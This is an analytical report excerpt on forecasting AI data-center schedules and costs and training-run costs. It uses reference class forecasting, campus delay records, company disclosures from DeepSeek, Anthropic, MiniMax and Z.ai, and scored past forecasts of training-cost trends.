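Here r is the correlation between past estimates and outcomes. If similar campuses cost $40 billion on average, a team expects to spend $30 billion, and r is 0.5, the corrected estimate is $35 billion, halfway between the two. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes this version and calls choosing the reference class a matter of "both art and science".

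The choice leaves room for the optimism that the method is supposed to remove. Planners may also lower the uplift because they think their project is safer than the others. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that this can bring the bias back unless they have objective evidence that the project is safer.

Flyvbjerg recommends the 50% uplift, the budget increase that leaves a 50% chance of overrun, for investors with many projects, since savings on some can pay for overruns on others. This works for rail, where the median overrun of 40% is close to the average of 45%. It would fail badly for IT, where the typical public project has no overrun and the 50% uplift would be about zero. As with weapon programs, an investor with many IT projects needs to budget for the average overrun, and with a fat tail, the total may still be far from that budget even across a large portfolio.

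### Whether the method improves accuracy

Flyvbjerg's 2006 paper says that experiments have shown reference class forecasting to be more accurate than conventional forecasting. In its main example, new college students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers. Expectations were 20% lower among students who first had to think about their own and their peers' entrance scores. This is evidence about overconfidence, but it is little evidence about railway costs. Flyvbjerg had no finished projects on which to test the new uplifts, and none of the several hundred transport forecasts his team had reviewed used the method.

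*The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) lists Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland among the places that have used reference class forecasting, but adoption doesn't show that the method works. Even a fall in overruns would be hard to interpret, because a larger budget reduces overruns whether or not the forecast is better. Flyvbjerg also acknowledges that contractors may spend a reserve because it exists. Final costs would then match the corrected budgets partly because the correction had raised those costs.

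If new projects resemble the old ones, an uplift should remove the average bias. It should still leave the errors on individual projects, as in the experiment with students' deadlines.

### The dispute over baselines and lying

The construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui have criticized the baselines and sampling in Flyvbjerg's work and disputed its claim that planners deliberately underestimate costs. Flyvbjerg and his coauthors had already responded to earlier versions of some of these objections in their 2002 study.

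The dispute over baselines is about which estimate to compare with the final cost. An estimate made when the decision to build is taken is based on an unfinished design, and the project may change later. Los Angeles, for example, added safer crossings, better sidewalks and new fences to a light rail line, so the final cost included improvements that were not in the estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that the early estimate is the one decision makers relied on, and that promoters often leave out items they know they will need.

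The choice of baseline makes a big difference to the measured overrun. The Suez Canal cost 20 times its earliest estimate but only three times the estimate from the year before construction began. Flyvbjerg's baseline seems right for deciding whether to trust a budget, but his critics' objection is reasonable if the aim is to measure estimators' skill. Forecasts of AI campuses for 2030 are made even before the decision to build, so adjusting them for overruns measured from that decision probably corrects them too little.

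The sample is also not random, since researchers can use only projects with both a budget and a recorded final cost. The 2002 study calls its results "most likely conservative", but it also says that it had too few private projects to tell whether they overrun less than public ones. This matters for AI campuses, which are mostly private.

The evidence that planners lie about costs is weaker than the evidence that budgets are too low. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that honest errors would fall evenly on both sides of the true cost and would shrink as forecasters learned. They also cite interviews in which US transit planners admitted to Martin Wachs that they had "cooked" forecasts to get projects started. These interviews are good evidence that some planners lie, but they cover few projects.

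Honest errors don't have to be symmetrical, however, as RAND's work on incomplete plant designs showed. Choosing the cheapest proposal can also favor estimates that are too low, even if every estimator is honest. Suppose a government has two proposals that would each really cost £100 million, and honest estimators misjudge each cost with a standard deviation of £30 million. If the government funds whichever looks cheaper, the winning estimate will average £83 million, which implies an overrun of about 20%. Honest estimates could therefore produce an overrun as large as the average for roads. The overrun would persist even if estimators knew about this effect, unless they corrected for it.

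The 2002 study said it had not conclusively proved that lying was the main cause of underestimated costs, and Flyvbjerg's 2006 paper gives optimism a larger role. The cause affects who will correct a forecast more than how large the correction should be. A promoter competing for money has little reason to adopt an uplift that makes its project look expensive.

### Planned and actual dates for AI campuses

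Stargate is a $500 billion data center program involving OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. Its flagship campus is in Abilene, Texas. In October 2024 the campus's backers expected a tenant to start occupying the first two buildings in the first half of 2025, according to Business Wire. Oracle began delivering chips in June 2025, so they arguably met that date. But Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the first building wasn't fully operational until late September and the second until late December.

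In March 2025 the campus's builder, Crusoe (2025), expected to finish six more buildings in mid-2026. A year later Crusoe (2026) moved the expected date to the end of 2026. Oracle said in September 2026 that its customer had six of the eight buildings, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened around November 1. By that estimate, the second phase took about 19 months instead of 15.

xAI built its first Colossus cluster in Memphis in 122 days, according to OODA Loop's *xAI’s Colossus 2*, helped by moving into an existing factory. For Colossus 2, xAI planned to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt (GW) in 12 months. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which takes the sizes of the chip clusters from SpaceX's stock-market filing, implies that this took between 13 and 16 months.

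In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast when five campuses would reach 1 GW of total power, including cooling and other overhead. That is roughly 770 megawatts (MW) for the computing equipment alone. Later site records give estimates for four of them:

| Campus | Forecast for 1 GW | Later estimate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months |
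| Colossus 2 (xAI) | February 2026 | By June 2026 | Up to 4 months |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | November 2026 | 4 months |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | April 2027 | 11 months |

All four of Epoch AI's forecast dates were too early, although it had satellite images, looked only two to eight months ahead and had no reason to flatter the builders. This fits the view that forecasters miss obstacles better than the view that they lie. The dates are rough because Epoch AI infers many of them from images of roofs and cooling equipment. Four sites are also too few to estimate how likely very long delays are, though one site accounts for about half of the total delay.

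A lack of power caused much of the delay at Prometheus. Meta put many of its chips in weatherproof tents, and Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* found in August 2026 that 12 completed tents couldn't operate until nearby gas plants were ready. Six of the tents may have to wait until July 2028. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) lists slow permits and shortages of equipment and labor as causes of delay across the industry.

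Wider surveys differ on how bad the delays are. Sightline Climate expected delays to 30–50% of the 16 GW due in 2026, according to Montgomery Investment Management's *Data centre bottlenecks valuations at risk*. SynMax's *Data center construction trends 2025-2027* (2026) tracked 138 projects by satellite and found that construction had become five months faster. The two findings are compatible because SynMax's covers only projects that broke ground. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* reports that 526 of 583 projects announced in 2025 hadn't reached construction.

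A reference class of completed campuses would also leave out canceled plans. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) describes how OpenAI planned to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but sent that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took an adjacent site. A list of planned and actual opening dates would show no delay for the abandoned expansion, but anyone who had counted on that expansion for a training run would have been wrong.

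### Missing data on costs

Much less is public about whether AI campuses cost more than planned. The venture that financed Abilene's first two buildings was worth $3.4 billion, or about $16.5 million per MW of computing equipment. Crusoe (2025) later announced $15 billion for the whole campus. If that includes the original sum, the six later buildings had about 14% more funding per MW. But these are funding totals rather than final costs, and the later buildings may include extra power equipment.

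Epoch AI estimates Abilene's cost at $31.2 billion, including chips, based on the site's power. Its estimates for Abilene, New Carlisle, Prometheus and Colossus 2 all come to about $38 million per MW. When it lowered Abilene's projected power from 843 to 824 MW, the projected cost fell from $31.9 billion to $31.2 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. These estimates are useful for comparing the sizes of campuses but not for detecting cost overruns.

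There are reasons to expect some cost overruns at AI data centers. Quartz (2026) reports a forecast that transformer prices will rise another 20–30% in the coming years, and says that data center construction jobs pay up to 30% more than other construction jobs.

### Choosing a reference class

The best reference class would be other large AI data centers, but so far there is only a small set with schedule data. For costs, forecasters have to use overruns from other kinds of projects, and their choice greatly affects the estimate. By Epoch AI's 2025 figures, a campus with 1 GW of computing equipment costs $44 billion, including $30 billion for the equipment. Applying the average overrun for IT projects to the whole amount would raise it to $76 billion.

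That is probably much too high. The IT projects Flyvbjerg studied are best known for failures in custom software and systems, whereas mass-produced chips make up most of a campus's cost. In *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that custom design drives extreme overruns and that building from repeated modules reduces them. Abilene has eight similar buildings, and each can start operating before the others are finished.

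The other $14 billion pays for construction, cooling, electrical equipment and land, and this part resembles an infrastructure project. The consultancy magazine ThinkSet makes the same comparison, noting that electrical systems can be as costly and complex as the rest of the structure. Many campuses also have their own gas plants. The Lowy Institute puts fossil-fuel plants at the safer end of Flyvbjerg's ranking, along with solar and roads, but these plants still tend to run over budget. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* describes a study of 401 electricity projects in which more than 75% exceeded their budgets.

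Conventional power plants and large buildings are therefore the best comparison for this part of the cost. A cautious forecaster could assume a 66% overrun, the top of the range in UK guidance for unusual civil engineering. That would raise the $14 billion to $23 billion and the cost of the campus to $53 billion, 21% more than planned. Even the average nuclear overrun of 120% on this part would raise the total by only 38%. Changes in chip prices could matter more, but a forecaster should model those separately because construction records don't cover them.

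### A campus overrun and a training-run overrun

An overrun on a campus has a much smaller effect on the cost of training there. Suppose a model trains for nine months on the 1 GW campus. At the depreciation rate of 32% a year used earlier, the $30 billion of equipment loses about $7.2 billion in value. If the rest of the campus lasts 15 years, the run's share of its $14 billion cost is $0.7 billion. A 66% overrun on construction would raise that share to $1.2 billion, making the run about 6% more expensive, excluding electricity. If the rest of the campus lasted only five years, the increase would be 15%.

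An AI developer that rents computing capacity may not pay for a construction overrun at first. At Abilene, Crusoe built the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, so the contracts determine who pays for an overrun. OpenAI would pay for higher construction costs mainly through the price of future capacity.

An overrun on the training run itself adds chip-hours, and the cost rises in proportion. Crashes and slow recoveries made Reflection AI's Beam take 60% more chip-hours than it would have at its normal speed. The same overrun on the 1 GW campus would add 60% to the cost of the run, ten times the effect of the construction overrun. Training runs are also more like IT projects, because they depend on complicated software that developers keep changing. A reference class for training runs would need planned and actual chip-hours, which developers rarely publish. Extreme overruns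 may be rarer than in IT because developers can stop a run early.

Chips also lose value while they sit idle for lack of power. On this campus, a four-month delay reduces their value by about $3.2 billion. The usual formula for amortized cost omits this loss because it counts only from the start of training. It would make the delayed run look 10% cheaper, since the chips are worth less by then. A company that postpones its chip orders avoids most of the loss and may get newer chips.

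Late campuses therefore tend to lower the forecast cost of the most expensive run in a given year. If costs grow 2.4-fold a year and every large run slips by four months, the largest run on any date will cost about 25% less than the trend predicts. But the past trend already includes the delays of past campuses, so this correction is warranted only if delays are getting longer. SynMax's finding that construction has sped up is some evidence that they are not, at least for projects that break ground.

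## Bottom-up estimates checked against company disclosures

Developers rarely publish what a model cost to train, but a few have released enough information to check outside estimates. DeepSeek published its chip-hours, Anthropic gave an approximate cost for one model and an upper limit on the FLOP of most others, and three companies have disclosed their finances to sell shares.

### DeepSeek-V3

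DeepSeek's figure is the most complete. The Chinese company's December 2024 technical report for V3 lists 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, including 2.664 million for pretraining. DeepSeek multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour to get $5.576 million, so the dollar figure is its own bottom-up estimate and only the chip-hours are a record of actual use.

An outsider who knew only V3's size and the amount of training data would have estimated a cost close to DeepSeek's figure. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of six gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The midpoints of Denain and Wu's ranges are 23% utilization and $2.12 per chip-hour. At those values and the H800's 16-bit peak speed, the run would take 4.0 million chip-hours and cost $8.5 million, about 1.5 times DeepSeek's figure.

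Most of that gap comes from the number format, because DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers. For models trained that way, Denain and Wu use a peak of 1.513 × 10^15 FLOP per second, which lowers the estimate to $5.6 million. The match is partly luck, because doubling the 16-bit peak, which is closer to how the chip performs on paper, would give $4.3 million. Denain and Wu also chose their inputs more than a year after DeepSeek had published its chip-hours and its $2 price, so the test was not blind. Still, the comparison shows that the formula works to within a factor of 1.5 when a developer discloses parameters and tokens.

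In January 2025 Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day, as investors compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending, with little regard for the formula behind it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in an essay that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By that comparison, V3 cost perhaps a quarter to a ninth as much, and it came out later, when the same capability should have cost less anyway.

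SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the $5.6 million DeepSeek had published. Both figures can be right, although some readers concluded that DeepSeek had lied. The $1.6 billion is what it cost to acquire all the company's hardware, while the $5.6 million is the rental value of 2,048 chips for about two months.

DeepSeek wrote that its figure left out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. If V3's final run took the same share of research spending that Denain and Wu found at other companies, between about 10% and 23%, the research computing behind it would have cost $25 million to $58 million. V3 also drew on other people's research, and a developer that adopts a published method doesn't pay for the computation that went into developing it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier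 AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining innovations used in V3 and Meta's Llama 3 and estimates the computation that went into developing each. Among those that needed significant resources, the computation required doubled every year.

DeepSeek later reported an even smaller figure, $294,000, for its reasoning model R1. This covers the training added to V3 but not the cost of V3 itself.

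### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, treated Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a 10^26 FLOP model in a piece from early 2025. Anthropic then told him that it wasn't one. In a note that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces, Mollick reports that the model cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train and that Anthropic expected later models to be much larger.

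Under the earlier assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP has a median cost of $260 million. If "a few tens of millions" means $20 million to $50 million, Mollick's classification implied a cost 5 to 13 times too high. Chip prices and utilization can't explain a gap that large, so the compute estimate was wrong. At the same cost per FLOP, the true figure was probably between 0.8 and 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

It is less clear what Anthropic's sum covers. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. The loss was 0.279 for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet in data that Anthropic released in December 2026, according to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Three successive models with the same loss may well share one pretrained base. If they do, the "few tens of millions" could include the base or cover only the training added to it,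 as with DeepSeek's R1. Denain and Wu avoid this problem by adding up all of a company's models and counting each base once, but that doesn't work for a single model unless its history is known.

### The 10^26 ceiling

Jared Kaplan stated that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he also wrote that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high, and that many of the models used considerably less than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, confirmed that the count includes reinforcement learning.

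The ceiling in dollars is roughly $260 million, with an 80% range of $150 million to $450 million. A model that used a quarter of the ceiling would cost around $65 million. These figures use H100 prices, which only approximate Anthropic's costs because it trains partly on Amazon's and Google's chips.

The ceiling on FLOP also limits cost, but only loosely, because it doesn't separate pretraining from reinforcement learning, where each operation costs more. If half of the 10^26 operations were reinforcement learning at 5% utilization, the run priced earlier at $160 million would cost $640 million. Anthropic hasn't published how its operations are split between the two.

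Kaplan goes further and argues that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run passing 10^26 FLOP, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research. If so, and if a dollar kept buying 40% more computation each year, the largest run a leading developer needed would cost about $70 million by the end of 2030, whereas every trend line in cost slopes upward. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need huge amounts of it.

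One likely reason outsiders would guess too high is that they infer compute from capability. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year, so an estimator who assumed Anthropic was using year-old methods would mistake a model trained with 10^26 FLOP for one trained with 6 × 10^26. Reinforcement learning makes the inference less reliable. On a capability index that Anthropic computes from many benchmarks, OpenAI's o3 scores 149 and GPT-4.5 scores 137, according to 凤凰网. But GPT-4.5 has the lower pretraining loss, 0.876 against 0.902, which suggests that OpenAI used more compute to pretrain it. Ranking the two models' pretraining compute by their benchmark scores would therefore probably give the wrong order.

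### How one estimator revised a guess

Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of model sizes on the forum LessWrong, reacted to Anthropic's statement within a day, in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4.x models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure, Nesov thought that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below 10^26, and listed what would have to change:

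| Assumption about Opus 4.x | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Utilization when serving customers | 60–70% | About 40% |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Hardware needed | 50,000 H100s | 25,000 H100s |

Nesov sets the number of tokens as a multiple of the model's size, so the size enters the rule of six twice:

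Training compute = 6 × tokens per parameter × parameters²

The old assumptions give 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP and the new ones 7.3 × 10^25, a fourfold drop. Halving the tokens per parameter accounts for a factor of 2. Cutting the parameters by less than a third accounts for the remaining factor of 2.1, because compute grows with the square of the parameter count when the tokens per parameter are fixed.

The utilization in the table is for serving the model to customers. It matters because Nesov estimated the model's size partly from Anthropic's profit margins, and a smaller model is cheaper to serve. Keeping 120 tokens per parameter would have meant halving the model, and at the old utilization the estimated margins would then have been higher than Anthropic's actual ones. To match the actual margins, the chips would have had to run at only about 30% of their capacity. Nesov compromised on fewer tokens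 per parameter, a somewhat larger model and utilization of around 40%.

The new estimate cut the compute by a factor of four but the hardware needed only by half, because an H100 runs half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones. At 40% utilization and $2 per H100-hour, training would have cost about $210 million under the old estimate and about $100 million under the new one, so the old estimate was too high by a factor of about two in dollars and four in FLOP. Nesov also cut an estimate for Anthropic's next big pretraining run, which the company has postponed to January 2027, from 6 × 10^27 8-bit operations to 1.5 × 10^27 16-bit ones. Nvidia's Rubin chips, by Nesov's account, run 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so the revised run would need slightly more chip time on them than the original, despite using a quarter as many operations.

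A single inequality can't determine this many unknowns. A model with 370 billion active parameters, trained on 120 tokens per active parameter, would also fall just under 10^26. Nesov's new set of values is a sensible guess, but another disclosure could overturn it as quickly as this one overturned the last. Kaplan also wrote "most", so some models could exceed the ceiling. Nesov thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models probably did, and uses 3 × 10^26 for Fable 5.0 as an illustration.

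### Research computing behind the final run

The filings of MiniMax and Z.ai, which listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, make it possible to check a different part of a bottom-up estimate, the multiple that converts the cost of final runs into the cost of research. The companies reported what they had spent on research computing. Denain and Wu then estimated the cost of each company's final runs from published details of its models:

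| Company | Research computing | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | $141 million | About $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | About $27 million | 12.3% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | About $480 million | 9.6% |

Every figure in the OpenAI row is an estimate, but the first-column figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their prospectuses. Multiplying the cost of the final runs by 2.2, Cottier and colleagues' median multiple, gives $70 million for MiniMax, half its reported figure, and $59 million for Z.ai, little more than a quarter of its reported figure. However, Cottier and colleagues meant their multiple for a single model, not for a company's whole budget.

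The difference between MiniMax and Z.ai is much less certain. Of the two, only MiniMax fits the expectation that a company behind the frontier would copy what works and so spend more of its money on final runs. But MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu could only estimate that that model's final run cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share drops to 12.2%, which they call a lower bound because MiniMax's total still includes the research done for Hailuo.

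Timing affects all three rows. Denain and Wu matched each period of spending to the models released one quarter later. When a company's spending grows fourfold a year, using spending from one quarter too late lowers the share by about 30%. Z.ai's spending was growing at least that fast. Epoch AI attributes $183 million of research computing to the first half of 2025, most of the $216 million that Denain and Wu give for the full year to June. Some of that money probably paid for models released after the period they examined, which would make the calculated share too low. However, the $216 million covers only computing services Z.ai bought from others, so its actual total was higher and the share lower.

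The filings also give newer figures for the split between computing and staff costs. Research computing made up 75% of the combined cost of research computing and staff at MiniMax in the first three quarters of 2025, and 72% at Z.ai in the first half. The staff figures cover the whole company, so computing's share of research costs alone is even higher. Cottier and colleagues had found that hardware made up 47–64% of development costs. An estimator who still adds 50% or more of computing costs to cover salaries is likely to add too much.

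### Company spending and the cost of a run

Anthropic's filing for a US stock-market listing reports the company's total compute spending but not the cost of any individual model. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of its revenue, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Personnel cost $1.7 billion. A final training run of 10^26 FLOP, at $260 million, would be under 3% of that quarter's compute and infrastructure spending.

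Anthropic's compute spending has also grown faster than most estimates of the cost of a training run. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, Epoch AI, 2026) compares the latest quarter's spending, close to $40 billion at an annual rate, with $433 million in all of 2023. If company spending grows fourfold a year and the cost of final runs grows 2.4-fold, a run's cost as a share of spending shrinks by 40% every year. A run that started at 10% of spending would be at about 2% three years later. If run costs instead grew 3.5-fold a year, the rate on Epoch AI's dashboard, the share would still be nearly 7%. The disclosures about Claude can't settle which rate is right. An increase from a few tens of millions of dollars in early 2025 to at most $260 million in 2026 is compatible with either, because the second figure is only a ceiling.

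Part of Anthropic's compute spending goes to serving customers rather than training models. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for customers' use, so research took about 60% of the total. In the first three quarters of 2026, Anthropic spent roughly $18.5 billion on compute. A dozen training runs in that time, each at the ceiling of $260 million, would have taken 28% of research spending if research still accounted for 60% of the total, or 42% if its share had fallen to 40%. The real proportion was probably lower because many of the models cost much less than the ceiling, unless a few very large runs made up the difference. This is consistent with what Denain and Wu found elsewhere.

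Anthropic expects its spending to keep rising. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports commitments of about $895.4 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure. That equals more than 22 years of spending at the third quarter's rate. Forecasters could not have derived this figure from the cost of training Claude, nor can they use it to calculate the cost of the next Claude.

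The filing also suggests that bottom-up estimates may assume too low a price per chip-hour. About $5.0 billion of the quarter's compute came under short-term commitments, which Anthropic says cost "significantly more" than its multi-year ones. Epoch AI describes one large rental that covers all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. If the full $15 billion paid only for Colossus 1, the price would be $5.71 per H100-hour. The true price is lower because the deal includes part of Colossus 2, but an estimator who assumes $2 for a model trained on such capacity could easily underestimate the price by half.

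For OpenAI in 2025, $2 per H100-hour looks about right. OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of its data centers, which Epoch AI converts to the equivalent of about 400,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. If the number grew at a steady percentage rate, OpenAI had about 7.9 billion H100-hours available in 2025. The press reported that it spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year, or $2.03 per H100-hour. If the number grew linearly instead, the price falls to $1.74. This is a much better cross-check than the two matching prices for Grok 4, because the chip count comes from a disclosure about power and the spending figure comes from separate reports.

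Short-range reports of total spending have also been fairly accurate. In May 2026, Epoch AI cited reports that Anthropic's compute bill would reach about $6 billion in the second quarter. The filing implies $5.6 billion, or 48% of that quarter's $11.6 billion in revenue.

### Whether the errors lean one way

| Quantity | Outside estimate | Developer's figure | Estimate ÷ figure | Main source of the gap |
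|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, final run | $4.3–8.5 million | $5.6 million | 0.8–1.5 | Peak speed for the number format |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, final run | $260 million, from 10^26 FLOP | "A few tens of millions" | 5–13 | Training compute |
| Claude Opus 4.x, compute | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Probably under 10^26 | More than 3 | Model size and tokens per parameter |
| MiniMax, research computing | $70 million | $141 million | 0.5 | Multiple for experiments |
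| Z.ai, research computing | $59 million | $216 million | 0.3 | Multiple for experiments |
| Anthropic, all computing in one quarter | $6 billion | $5.6 billion | 1.1 | Little gap to explain |

Both large errors for single training runs were overestimates, and both errors for research budgets were underestimates. Two cases of each are very little evidence, and the cases aren't independent. Both overestimates concern Claude, whose developer trains more efficiently than outsiders assumed, and both underestimates come from the same multiple.

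Companies also choose when to disclose costs. Cottier and colleagues' range implies that a model's true cost will be less than half the central estimate about one time in six, even if estimators have no bias. If developers corrected only those cases, every correction would be downward, and the record would look like the Claude rows. A company whose model cost twice the published estimate has little reason to announce it. Altman's remark that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million is the one prominent statement that exceeded an outside estimate of the final run, and it may have referred to more than that run.

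Anthropic has reasons to publicize low numbers, since it is selling shares and investors like efficiency. According to 凤凰网, it has also argued since June 2026 that laws should apply to large developers from 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. A frontier model below the existing threshold strongly supports that change. These incentives don't make the statement doubtful, because a false one would be a serious legal risk during a share sale, but they help explain why the public learned about Claude's compute and not Gemini's. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. If other developers regularly published the same measurement, the timing of disclosures would matter less.

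Kaplan's claim is stronger evidence than Mollick's correction that public estimates run too high, because it describes public estimates in general and has a plausible mechanism. Estimators who can't see what hardware a developer used infer a model's compute from its capability, and they tend to assume older methods than the developer's. For Claude models estimated this way, it seems reasonable to expect the FLOP figures to be several times too high and the dollar figures to be too high by perhaps a factor of two. There is no comparable reason to lower an estimate that starts from a known cluster, such as the one for Grok 4, and in 2026 the error in rental prices probably makes cost estimates too low.

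## Past forecasts of AI training costs, scored

Company disclosures test estimates of runs that have already happened. Testing a forecast takes a number that somebody published in advance, the date it was for, and an estimate of what happened. The simplest score is a ratio:

Score = forecast ÷ outcome

A score of 2 is as bad as a score of 0.5, since both forecasts are wrong by a factor of two.

### GPT-4's cost extended to 2025 and 2026

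Cottier and colleagues published their trend of 2.4-fold yearly growth in 2024, so later models are a fair test of it. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, 2.33 years after GPT-4:

$40 million × 2.4^2.33 = $40 million × 7.7 = $310 million

Epoch AI estimated from chip-hours that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. The forecast's score is therefore 0.63, which means it was more than a third too low. Costs had grown 2.9-fold a year between the two models, the top of the range that Cottier and colleagues gave, and a forecast using that rate would have been $480 million. A forecast that assumed no growth would have been $40 million, with a score of 0.08.

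Another year of 2.4-fold growth brings the forecast for July 2026 to $740 million. At the start of December 2026, Grok 4 was still the latest and most expensive model in Epoch AI's cost table, which lists it at a rounded $500 million. The score for July 2026 is therefore at most 1.5. It would be lower if another developer had spent more by then on a run that outsiders can't price. Poleg warns in *The price of the frontier* that the record can also change as Epoch AI adds estimates.

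The score also depends heavily on the month in which somebody checks it:

| Date | Trend from GPT-4 | Most expensive run in the table | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | $130 million | Llama 3.1 405B, $50 million | 2.6 |
| June 2025 | $290 million | Llama 3.1 405B, $50 million | 5.7 |
| July 2025 | $310 million | Grok 4, $490 million | 0.6 |
| July 2026 | $740 million | Grok 4, $500 million | At most 1.5 |

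The record cost of a training run rises in jumps while the trend line rises smoothly, so the forecast's score can change sharply within a month. By the table, the forecast was almost six times too high in June 2025 and too low a month later. The June score is so high partly because the table leaves out GPT-4.5, which was released that February. If the table included that model at $390 million, the midpoint of Epoch AI's ranges for it, the June score would be 0.7.

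Over a longer period the jumps matter less. The most expensive run in the table before 2020 is OpenAI Five, at $4 million in December 2019. From that run to Grok 4, the record cost grew 2.4-fold a year.

### The 3.4-month doubling

In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then both at OpenAI, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. They thought the trend could continue for several more years because the largest runs used hardware that cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on hardware.

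The largest training run in "AI and Compute" was AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, at about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. At the reported doubling time of 3.4 months, the largest run would have reached about 9 × 10^25 FLOP by the time GPT-3 came out 31 months later. GPT-3 used 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero, so the extrapolation was almost 300 times too high within three years.

Ryan Carey replied within two months, in *Interpreting AI Compute Trends* (2018), that growth this fast would soon become unaffordable. Chips were getting cheaper far too slowly to offset it, and Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 more years, depending on how much anyone would spend. For example, if compute grows 11.5-fold a year and a dollar buys 40% more computation each year, costs grow about eightfold a year. Starting from $5 million of hardware in 2018, they pass 1% of US GDP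 in about five years.

Carey was right that the trend would end, but it ended well before training became unaffordable. Epoch AI estimates GPT-3's amortized cost at only $2 million, and OpenAI's backers could have paid for a much larger training run. Affordability limits how long a trend can last, but the trend may end years earlier for unrelated reasons.

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made a similar argument in 2022. They calculated that if the 3.4-month trend continued, the largest run would cost as much as US GDP by about 2026. They therefore expected the trend to slow because of cost, a limited supply of AI chips, and the difficulty of coordinating so many processors in one run. Developers would then have to rely more on better algorithms.

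Growth did turn out much slower than 11.5-fold a year. The largest run in Epoch AI's table when Lohn and Musser wrote was Google's FLAN, from September 2021. From FLAN to Grok 4, compute grew about 4.2-fold a year, which is still a 250-fold increase in under four years. The slowdown did not mean that compute would soon stop mattering, and Lohn and Musser didn't claim that it would.

### Spending paths and statements from inside

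In a 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double about every two years, up to a ceiling of around 1% of GDP. She based this on her judgment of what companies could afford and would find worthwhile. The 2025 figure scores 2.0 against Grok 4, which is good for a five-year forecast made when the most expensive run so far had cost $4 million.

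Cottier's 2023 report contains two forecasts that differ mostly in how much judgment went into them. Extending the trend for all systems from Minerva's $3.3 million gives about $100 million for July 2025, a fifth of what Grok 4 cost. Cottier substituted $380 million for 2025, about four-fifths of Grok 4's cost, so the adjustment made this forecast much more accurate. Cottier also adjusted growth downward from 2025 onward, but that forecast extends decades ahead and can't be fully scored yet.

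Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, discussed training costs again in April 2024 on a *New York Times* podcast with Ezra Klein. He said that models already in training, due for release later that year or early in 2025, cost close to $1 billion, and he expected costs of $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. A few months later, on a podcast from Norway's sovereign wealth fund, he spoke of costs of $10 billion or even $100 billion by 2025, 2026 or perhaps 2027.

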